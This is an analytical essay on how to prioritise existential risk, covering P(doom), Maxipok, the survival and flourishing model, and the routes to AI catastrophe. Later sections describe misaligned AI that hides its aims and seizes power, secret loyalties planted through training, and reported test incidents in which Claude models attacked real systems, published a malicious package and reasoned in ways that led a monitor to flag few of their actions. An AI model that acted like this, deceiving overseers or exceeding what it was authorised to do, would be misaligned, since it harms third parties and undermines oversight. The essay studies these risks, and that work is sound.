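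This is a good way to find out why people disagree, but it can miss what a planner needs to know. P(doom) is 30% in both World 1 and World 2, so learning which one holds would score zero as a question about P(doom), yet it is worth a full point to the planner. News that every route was twice as likely as people had thought would score very highly but leave the three actions in the same order. McCaslin and colleagues do see their questions as the start of a longer process, in which forecasters later estimate how far particular policies would reduce the risk.

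The underlying problem is old. In *Economics of Information Systems*, the economist Jacob Marschak (1969) quotes the engineer Ronald Howard on the measure of information that communications engineers use, which depends only on probabilities. By this measure, if losing everything on the stock market is as likely as eating whale steak for dinner, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard thought no such measure could capture why uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

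### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the same reasoning to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), using rough figures from published research. The calculation compares two precautions, a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids and a year's supply of basic food for everyone on Earth, costing $1.8 trillion.

Barrett lists the effect of each precaution on each risk. Deflection helps only against visible asteroids and comets. Stored food helps people survive either the impact of an undetected dark comet or a nuclear war that ruins harvests.

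If the analysis covers only impacts from space, deflection reduces the risk of catastrophe about twenty times as much per dollar as food does. If it also includes nuclear war, which Barrett takes to be far more likely than an impact, food becomes about two and a half times as cost-effective as deflection. The better choice is also less certain, since deflection still has a 20% chance of being more cost-effective. This is partly why the value of perfect information about the risks and precautions rises from $400 million to $2 billion.

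Barrett calls the model notional, and real research never provides perfect information, so $2 billion is an upper limit. The comparison also differs from the two invented worlds because adding nuclear war raises the total risk as well as changing its causes. But no one could have concluded from the higher total alone that they should buy food, because that conclusion depends on knowing that food helps in a nuclear winter and asteroid deflection does not.

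Barrett ends with one number for each precaution, its reduction in risk per dollar. This use of a single scale is harmless because the list of causes and effects comes first.

A list of causes can also be too short. Someone who studied only asteroids would never discover how useful food is against other disasters. Baum and Barrett therefore recommend a single study of all global catastrophic risks and the options for reducing them. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck reach a similar conclusion in their research on catastrophes, as summarised by the American Economic Association, and note that cost-benefit studies usually consider one threat at a time.

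### When two futures can share a label

A planner needs a rule for telling which differences between futures matter to a decision. *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (Marschak, 1963) gives a simple one, which can be stated with a table that has a row for each available action and a column for each state of the world. Each cell contains the benefit of that action in that state. A planner can merge two states without loss if their columns are identical, meaning that each available action has the same benefit in both states.

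Whether two things are equivalent depends on the purpose. Marschak observes that a gallon of whiskey and a gallon of gasoline cost the same to transport over 100 miles. A haulier can treat them as the same cargo, even though they are not interchangeable to a customer.

The columns for World 1 and World 2 match only in the row for doing nothing. Marschak adds that a planner can delete any action if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. Action A beats doing nothing and the central project in both worlds, so the planner can delete both rows, leaving only A and B. P(doom) therefore describes the two worlds under an option that a planner with access to A should never choose.

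Marschak also proves that blurring information before passing it on can never make it worth more, whatever the recipient's values and options. Reporting only the total of the four routes is one way to blur an estimate. In the example the total is 30% in both worlds, so the recipient learns nothing about which world they are in and still expects 74.6 points. They can't work out the four figures from the total, but if given all four, they could still add them up.

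An action is rarely worth exactly the same in different situations, but a near match is often good enough to group those situations together. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) covers problems where a decision-maker acts many times and each action changes the situation. It proves that if every action is worth nearly the same in all the situations in a group, the best action for the group is nearly the best in each of them.

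If no action's value differs by more than half a point between two worlds, a planner who treats them as one can lose at most 1 point on a single choice. In the invented example, the values differ by 5.2 points for action A, 2.4 for B and 6.4 for C, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

### When one scale is enough

A planner with only one available action can often ignore the causes, provided the action makes no route worse. If action B were the only option and cost nothing, it would be the right choice in both worlds. If it cost the equivalent of 2 points of value, it would be worth taking in World 1, where it gains 4, but not in World 2, where it gains 1.6. If the only option were the central project, the planner would need to know the causes even if the project were free, because it does harm in one world and good in the other.

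One scale is also enough if each action cuts the probability of every route to a bad future by a single proportion. An action that cuts them all by 20% is better than one that cuts them all by 10%, however likely each route is and however bad the future it leads to. Such actions are hard to find. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish uncontrolled AI, harmful use, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure to deploy AI, and note that these need not share causes or safeguards. A delay that gave people more time to work on every danger might come close to reducing them all equally, although enforcing it could require someone to hold a lot of power.

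A known and fixed mix of routes is also sufficient. If everyone accepts the proportions in World 1, action B is best whether P(doom) is 30% or 15%. The planner then still needs to know only P(doom), which determines whether B gains 4 points or 2, and so how much to spend on it.

But the mix rarely stays fixed, because successful precautions change it. After action B, power concentration in World 1 falls from 10% to 6%. If each action had the same proportional effects in a second round, A would gain 2.8 points and repeating B would gain 2.4, so a planner who kept following the original ranking would wrongly choose B again. The central project, which did harm before, would now gain 0.8 points.

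### The careful user of expected value

A defender of the single scale can reply that nobody who understood expected value would make these mistakes. Calculating it requires working out how each action changes each outcome, so a careful planner never ignores the causes.

The objection describes the theory correctly. The example uses only expected value, which gives the right answer in both worlds. The objection also fairly limits the criticism, which applies to P(doom) as a description of the world and not to ranking actions by a number.

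But the theory leaves the planner to decide which outcomes to list. The planner could list only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and estimate how the central project would change the odds. If all catastrophes are equally bad and the estimate is accurate, the answer will be correct. However, an accurate estimate seems to require thinking about the routes to catastrophe. A planner who has misalignment in mind will notice that the project makes AI safer and may overlook how it helps a potential dictator.

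Even if a forecaster considered every route to doom, most people who hear the resulting P(doom) receive only the total. *Don't focus on updating P doom* makes a related complaint that people often discuss AI research news in terms of whether P(doom) has gone up or down. Knowing that the number has moved doesn't help a policymaker write a liability law or an engineer train a model whose stated reasoning can be trusted.

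People can make poor decisions even when they have all the causes in front of them. In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues told 783 online participants the probabilities of three disasters and how far spending would reduce each one. The participants had to divide an imaginary $100 million to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Professional planners might do better than members of the public in a 15-minute task, but the result suggests that someone needs to calculate a number for each action as well as list the causes.

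A better argument for a short summary is that detail takes time and attention. Marschak's theorem assumes that the recipient can use any amount of information without spending resources. Marschak knew that this is unrealistic and allows for condensed messages when full ones would take too many resources, but the right way to condense depends on what the recipient has to decide. In the invented example, an adviser who could send the planner only one number should therefore send the probability of World 1 rather than P(doom), because the planner should choose B if that probability is above 74% and A if it is below.

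## Are likely futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

If every possible future were worth either 0 or 100, ranking actions by their chance of bringing about a good future would always match ranking them by expected value. In the two invented worlds, this stopped being true once a future under concentrated power was worth 30 instead of 0. So whether a planner can safely consider only the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on how the likely futures are spread between the worst and the best.

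### Bostrom's rule of thumb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, which is based only on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome without such a catastrophe.

The reasoning behind it starts from the size of the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers how many happy lives advanced technology could support across the reachable universe. Each year of delay means a great many of those lives are never lived, but he concludes that standard utilitarians should put safety (the probability that people eventually settle space at all) before speed. As a rough illustration, if civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of never settling space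 by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, as much as avoiding ten million years of delay.

This comparison favours safety over speed but leaves out the quality of the future, an objection Beckstead (2013) raised in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He uses "trajectory change" for any lasting shift in how the world develops, and treats preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. The United States Constitution is a smaller one, because the particular men who wrote it could easily have written it differently and it is now hard to change. Improving a social norm so that the future goes a millionth better would do less good than preventing extinction, but it could still be the better project if the norm is much easier to change or far fewer people are working on it.

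In an email reply that Beckstead published, Bostrom pointed out that getting permanently stuck in "some radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe. He said his concept is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, planners need "a more complicated calculation". He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. But he conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

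He also warned that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it until it becomes "do what is best", which is true but useless. Maxipok at least gives people a goal they can act on, and governments can agree on what to prevent even if they would never agree on an ideal future.

### Two ways to improve the future

The most detailed reply to Bostrom is Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which people simply waste the time or money that the action would have taken. The gain in expected value is then

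ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

where

- ΔEV_x is the gain from action x over the baseline
- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take action x
- P_b is the same probability under the baseline
- K_x is the expected value of the future if people take action x and avoid catastrophe
- K_b is the same expected value under the baseline

If a future after a catastrophe is worth 0, each option has an expected value of P × K, and the gain is P_xK_x − P_bK_b. Subtracting and adding P_xK_b splits this gain into the two terms above. MacAskill and Assadi call (P_x − P_b)K_b the existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call P_x(K_x − K_b) the trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

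The strong world government described earlier removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently lowers value by 5%, so P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is 1 and K_x is 0.95.

existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The overall impact is −0.04, but someone following Maxipok would count only the +0.01 and support the government.

A rule of thumb can still be useful despite one invented counterexample, so MacAskill and Assadi test a weaker version. They ask whether, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean at least 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" at least 88%. Even this version fails in the world-government case, because rejecting the government is the best choice overall but achieves none of the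 available reduction in risk. If important real decisions resemble this case, the rule will mislead people where mistakes do the most harm.

### Dichotomy

Maxipok could be justified by a claim that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Dichotomy says that likely futures fall into two tight clusters, one of low or near-zero value and one of high value, with very little in between. This must hold whatever people do, so that no action can move a future outside the two clusters. An action can then help only by shifting probability from the low cluster to the high one.

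They also assume, for the sake of argument, that people can meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

Two clusters of likely futures are not enough to justify Maxipok. The differences people can make within the high cluster must also be small compared with the changes they can make to the risk of catastrophe. A future worth 95% of the best would surely belong to the high cluster, yet losing the other 5% outweighs removing a 1% risk of extinction. The same loss matters little next to a programme that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points.

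### Would surviving civilisations converge?

One defence of Dichotomy builds on Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this process to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would eventually reach 90%.

One test of the idea is to imagine an immortal dictator who controls a perfectly stable world. That world could be anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded to change plans.

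Another argument for convergence, from economics, is that in a rich enough civilisation, even a weak desire to do good could lead people to spend nearly all their resources on moral goals. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. As an invented example, let U = ln(x) + 0.001y. An extra unit of x then adds about 1/x, and an extra unit of y adds 0.001, so this person spends the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral goals. With 2,000 units they would give away half, and with a million they would give away 99.9%.

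The argument establishes that desires that can never be fully satisfied will prevail, and MacAskill and Assadi point out that such desires need not be moral. Some people may want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. One person can satisfy the desire to be the richest person alive, but if many people share it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral desires can also be mistaken, and a society could sincerely use a galaxy's resources to build temples to its god. Convergence is possible, but it would need people to discover the right values, care about them and remain free to act on them.

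### Is there a ceiling on value?

Another defence is that an excellent future might be easy to reach because goodness has an upper limit. One such view, bounded total utilitarianism, values an outcome at

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where vᵢ is the wellbeing of individual i, and f always rises but never passes a fixed maximum. The hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens out as it approaches 1, is an example. With this f, a total wellbeing of 3 has a value of about 0.995, and a total ten times larger has a value of almost exactly 1. A civilisation that reached 3 would have almost nothing left to gain, so survival would be nearly all that mattered.

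Ordinary intuitions give this view some support. In a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill compares two options. One is a guaranteed utopia in our solar system, with a large, free and very happy population. The other is a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value were proportional to size, the gamble would be worth twice as much as the guaranteed utopia (0.1 × 20 = 2), and people ought to take it. MacAskill finds that conclusion problematic, though he says views on which value levels off have serious problems too.

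One requirement is that the ceiling on value be low enough that most surviving civilisations get close to it, but high enough that the present world hasn't. If the present world were already close, there would be no enormous future value to protect.

The total inside f also includes everyone else who has ever lived, and possibly aliens, so the best action today would depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd. If that background total is huge, anything humans do covers only a tiny stretch of the curve, which is almost straight. Someone who believes in a ceiling should therefore act much like someone who doesn't, except that losses would count for more than gains.

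Suffering weakens the defence further. Even if a utopia ten times larger is hardly better, a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. MacAskill and Assadi infer that value has no lower limit comparable to its upper limit. Futures with great suffering could then differ enormously in value, so they would not form a cluster. Since there are about 10²² reachable star systems, the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. A one-in-10²² chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so this view would be a poor basis for a rule about avoiding extinction.

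### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of matter and energy produces vastly more value than ordinary good uses. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computation creates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation would then either produce valorium and be enormously good, or produce something else and be nearly worthless by comparison. Their precise version of Dichotomy holds only if likely uses that are positive but well short of the best create, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as valorium from the same resources.

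Whether likely futures are either excellent or nearly worthless depends on how future people are likely to use matter. Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, that does not show that likely futures split this way. Almost every arrangement also fails to be a car, but a car factory is still likely to produce one.

The evidence on whether the best experiences are far better than ordinary good ones is thin and points both ways. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and pleasure may work similarly.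 Both patterns could hold. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between two options. The first is ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The second is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best moments of their life should prefer the gamble, but few people seem likely to.

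We may simply be failing to imagine joys as intense as the worst human pain. Evolution would have favored extreme pain because an animal can die within minutes, while nothing good can improve its chances of reproducing that quickly. Minds with a different origin might be capable of such joys. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic, which seems right because most of the evidence comes from one species and the claim covers every mind that might ever exist.

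### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of the future. If groups that produce it hold 30% of all resources, the future gets roughly 30% of its possible value. The future could then fall between excellent and nearly worthless, and giving people with better values slightly more influence would slightly improve it, even if doing so prevents no catastrophe.

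If a very large number of groups shared the resources, their good and bad choices might average out. Suppose each of a million groups has an independent 30% chance of choosing well. The total would almost always be near 30%, so futures would form two clusters after all, at 0% and at 30%. Dichotomy would still fail, because an action that raised each group's chance to 40% would move the upper cluster to 40%.

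MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be confident about any of these questions. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. In the world government example, let q be the probability that the 5% loss would be real and permanent, and suppose that otherwise the future would be equally good with or without the government. The expected gain from the government is then 0.01 − 0.05q, which is negative whenever q is above 20%. A planner who was 75% sure that the loss would disappear should still vote against the government.

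This calculation assumes that a unit of value counts equally under every theory, which a defender of Dichotomy could dispute. If far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, it could dominate the decision even at a low probability. MacAskill and Assadi try several methods of putting moral theories on a common scale. None of them gives higher stakes to a theory with a low ceiling on value, but some do give higher stakes to the valorium theory.

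They reject those methods because the reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a theory on which the best use is 1,000 times better than ordinary ones gets extra weight for its high stakes, so should a theory on which it is 100,000 times better. It is hard to justify being a hundred times less confident in the second theory, so it contributes more to the average. The same reasoning then applies to even more extreme theories, and the expected value grows without limit.

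### Do early choices wash out?

Maxipok could be right for a different reason. Perhaps only extinction has lasting effects, while the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in moral outlook fade over thousands of years.

This would support a narrower rule than Maxipok. If AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, a civilisation that began with humans would still exist. Someone who thought that only the survival of such a civilisation had lasting effects would have little reason to work on AI alignment, even though misaligned AI is usually near the top of lists of existential risks.

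In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen told MacAskill that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions seem much more likely to fade unless something locks them in. He asked whether the case for making the future better depends on expecting lock-in soon.

MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely than extinction", and gave two ways it could happen. AI systems could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely because, unlike human officials, they can make exact copies of themselves and check those copies against stored originals to make sure their goals haven't drifted. The distances between star systems might also make them easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled one first could keep it.

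Today's choices can matter even if neither of these happens soon. MacAskill compares this indirect influence to one billiard ball knocking another towards the pocket. For example, a dictator who could hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and advanced AI might arrive during those twenty.

Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said a lot depends on the definition of lock-in and that he hadn't thought about it much. The disagreement is hard to settle because no one has observed either event.

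The value of preventing extinction also depends on something lasting, as Mogensen recognised. Suppose the risk of extinction were 10% in every century forever. Humanity could expect to survive nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to ten. This gain is worthwhile but not astronomical. The stakes behind Maxipok are vast only if the danger is temporary and civilisation becomes very safe afterwards. Anyone who believes this already accepts that events in the next century or so could put the world into a lasting state, so it would be odd for them to be sure that values could not last as long as safety.

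### Surviving and flourishing

The model in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) separates catastrophe from all other outcomes, but also measures how good those other outcomes are. Surviving (S) is the probability that we get through this century without anything that guarantees a future of almost no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we do, as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible" future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

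expected value of the future ≈ S × F

MacAskill (2026) explains in *Supplement* why two factors are enough. Futures in which civilisation doesn't survive contribute almost no value, so the model leaves them out. Civilisation would also have to survive later centuries, but if today's actions can't change that probability, it multiplies the value of every option by the same number and doesn't affect their ranking.

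MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, and he says that they are close to his own views.

| Change | Calculation | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% | – |
| Surviving rises to 100% | 1 × 0.1 | 10% | 2 points |
| Flourishing rises to 12.5% | 0.8 × 0.125 | 10% | 2 points |
| Flourishing rises to 100% | 0.8 × 1 | 80% | 72 points |

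On these numbers, the shortfall in Flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S), which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. The ratio is very sensitive to both estimates. It is only 1.9 when S is 65% and F is 50%, but 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%.

The argument depends on optimism about survival, and Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* acknowledges that the argument doesn't work for people with a very high P(doom). Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, told the symposium that without one, misaligned AI had a roughly 90% chance of wiping out the biosphere this century. Someone who therefore put S at 10% and agreed with MacAskill that F is 10% would consider the two problems equally large.

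The size of a problem also doesn't determine how much good anyone can do by working on it. Nobody knows how to raise Flourishing to 100%, and MacAskill writes that if the case for working on it fails, it is probably because progress is too hard.

The two factors may not be independent either. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is then 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance (38 ÷ 40) that the world they saved is the badly run one. The expected Flourishing of the saved world is only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what a calculation using the average would give.

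The model does better than P(doom) at distinguishing a mediocre future from a great one, but it still combines all the routes to disaster in one number, S. Extinction from an engineered disease and permanent rule by a valueless AI both lower S, and S doesn't show which is more likely. World 1 and World 2 would both have an S of 70%, although different actions were best in each. Power concentration doesn't have a fixed place in the model, because a dictatorship of almost no value lowers S while a slightly better one lowers F. *Better Futures* lists reducing the risk of human power concentration among promising ways to improve Flourishing.

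### Where catastrophe begins

Bostrom's remark that radically suboptimal lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes suggests the best defence of Maxipok, which Cotton-Barratt develops in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* in response to MacAskill and Assadi. He thinks their version of Dichotomy is implausibly strong and Bostrom would probably not have endorsed it. He finds a weaker version more attractive, on which most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best futures leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

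Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But he thinks Maxipok, as a heuristic, should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow, and that a single failure doesn't provide a better rule. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking instead for "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt objects that they never argue that people would do better by pursuing these than by following Maxipok.

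This defence uses a much broader definition of catastrophe than the Surviving and Flourishing model does. MacAskill counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship worth 5% of the best feasible future therefore counts as survival, but it could be a catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt's threshold.

| Future | Probability | Value |
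|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or rule by valueless AI | 20% | 0 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 30% | 5 |
| Divided world that wastes much of its potential | 40% | 40 |
| Near-best future | 10% | 95 |

If only the first row is a catastrophe, S is 80% and F is about 34%, and the shortfall in Flourishing is nearly eight times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. If the dictatorship is a catastrophe too, S is 50% and F is 51%, and the two problems are about equally large. The futures and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so some of the disagreement about whether to prioritise survival or flourishing is about which futures count as catastrophes.

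Maxipok remains a useful rule if the line is drawn high enough to include most bad lock-ins, although it still gives the wrong answer about a world government that reduces the future's value by 5%. It also becomes harder to apply. A planner can usually recognise extinction without a theory of politics. To judge whether a new constitution, or a treaty that divides up space, would permanently destroy nine-tenths of the future's value, the planner has to ask who would hold power under it, what they would want and whether anyone could later change it.

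## How do misalignment, misuse, power concentration and gradual disempowerment differ?

Misalignment, misuse, power concentration and gradual disempowerment can each end in an existential catastrophe, but they differ in ways a planner needs to know: what starts them, whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI has to be obedient, how fast events move, what warning people get, who ends up in power, and where someone could still intervene.

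### Misalignment

Misalignment starts in training. Developers reward an AI system for behaviour that human evaluators approve of, but they can't directly check which aims the system has learned. It may have learned the aims they wanted, or different ones that earned the same approval.

Even a harmless-looking goal can lead to disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells a thought experiment that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and the system takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. People are harmed because they need the same resources, not because the system is hostile to them.

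A capable system with the wrong aims also has a reason to hide them, because developers who noticed would retrain it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several accounts of how this could happen, including Ajeya Cotra's, in which the system behaves well during training to win trust, then seizes power after deployment so that it can permanently decide its own rewards. Human evaluators have so far been able to spot and penalise bad behaviour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this check fails once AI systems do things people can't notice or understand.

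Clumsy misaligned systems give plenty of warning, while very capable ones may give none, so a takeover could look sudden even if the AI had had the wrong aims for years. No person has to intend the harm, but the AI must disobey at some point. People can therefore step in while they train and test it, or later by restricting what it can reach and watching what it does, provided it can't yet defeat those restrictions.

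### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

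The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Once online, the model tried to set up an email account, which required a phone number. It searched unsuccessfully for cryptocurrency to buy one, then switched to a free email provider. It opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

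In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value. It had rerun Mythos 5 from the middle of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same outputs without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had shown what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

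This is good evidence for the early steps of the misalignment route. The models did harm that nobody had asked for, over runs lasting many hours, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning would have flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it would have flagged about 50%.

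Anthropic found none of the later steps, with no aims beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to conceal anything. The models had been told to attack something, so part of the failure was attacking the wrong target. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These records can't prove that no model has hidden aims. But a model with long-term plans would have had little reason to expose itself over a practice exercise, and recklessness explains the behaviour well enough.

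### Misuse

Misuse starts with someone who already wants to cause harm but lacks the skill, staff or time to do it. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin traces an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon from a model with the relevant knowledge, through the release of the weapon, to mass injury and death. Chin classes the risk as intentional and linear, with a direct path from cause to harm. The danger comes from an AI that works and obeys the attacker, who often has to get around the developer's safeguards.

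The word covers both a crowd of small attackers and a single powerful one, and these are quite different problems. Suppose n groups each have an independent chance p of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is about 63%. If only 500 groups can get the necessary AI, it falls to 39%. These invented numbers show why the danger from small attackers depends heavily on how many people have access. If the main danger is one government with a 1% chance of attacking, keeping the same AI away from amateurs doesn't change that chance.

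Powerful actors already have experts, so AI mostly gives them speed and scale. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). The company attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese state. Other governments can threaten to retaliate against a state, but not against a group that nobody has identified.

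Warning of misuse depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own models can watch for suspicious use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Nobody has a comparable view of how people use models that they download and run on their own machines.

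Attackers who only want to destroy gain no lasting power, so misuse is existential only if the damage is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki express the chance of an existential outcome through a catastrophe as

p_cat × (1 − Q_cat)

Here p_cat is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q_cat is the probability that it does not become existential. If an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 95% chance of recovering from it, the existential risk is 0.5%. Measures that help people recover reduce this risk even if they don't prevent any attacks.

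A bad enough attack could leave nobody in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If the attacker means to rule afterwards, the attack is a step towards power concentration.

### Power concentration

In the takeover by a head of state described earlier, obedient AI removed the ruler's need for people who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe another restraint that would disappear if machines, which have no ties to the population, replaced soldiers and police. Human security forces may overthrow a government that mistreats the people they come from, or stand aside while someone else does.

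In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how someone could use AI to seize power. The most direct way is to replace human staff with AI, so that they don't need people's cooperation. Either a head of state or the head of an AI company could do this. Each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money, and the danger appears only when enough of the army or civil service answers to the same person.

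A plotter with enough access to the training process could also give a model a secret loyalty. The model would work normally for its official users until it was time to act for the plotter. Because AI systems help build their successors, the model could pass the loyalty on, so the plotter might have to plant it only once. Even if an army divided command among many officers, a plotter could still use secret loyalties to take control of its AI-run equipment during a coup.

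The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a project that starts a few months ahead could end up with systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The few people leading that project would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, while everyone trying to stop them would have ordinary colleagues and weaker tools. Those leaders would also be well placed to build secret loyalty to themselves into the AI systems.

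Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people who control an aligned AGI could take power covertly, or manipulate a population into willingly accepting them as leaders, so power concentration need not look like a coup.

In power concentration, someone intends to take power, though they may believe that everyone will be better off for it, and they need AI that obeys them. Preparations could take years and the seizure itself perhaps days. Outsiders can see some of the preparations, such as who commands military systems and who can use the best models, but an AI's secret loyalty works only if nobody detects it. Almost all the chances to stop them come before one group controls enough AI to ignore everyone else.

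### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This may be less because people vote and choose what to buy than because these systems need human work and thought. That need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People spend their wages on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI works better and more cheaply than people, a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people's wants have less influence over what the economy produces. Workers and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

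Culture has had a different safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This never prevented harmful ideologies, but it limited how harmful they could become and still survive. If AI systems create and spread most stories and arguments, and provide most companionship, an ideology could keep spreading while it destroyed the people who believed it.

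States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would resemble a rentier state, which lives on revenue such as oil money and has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could also help the government predict and prevent protests, and write laws so complicated that people need AI to understand them.

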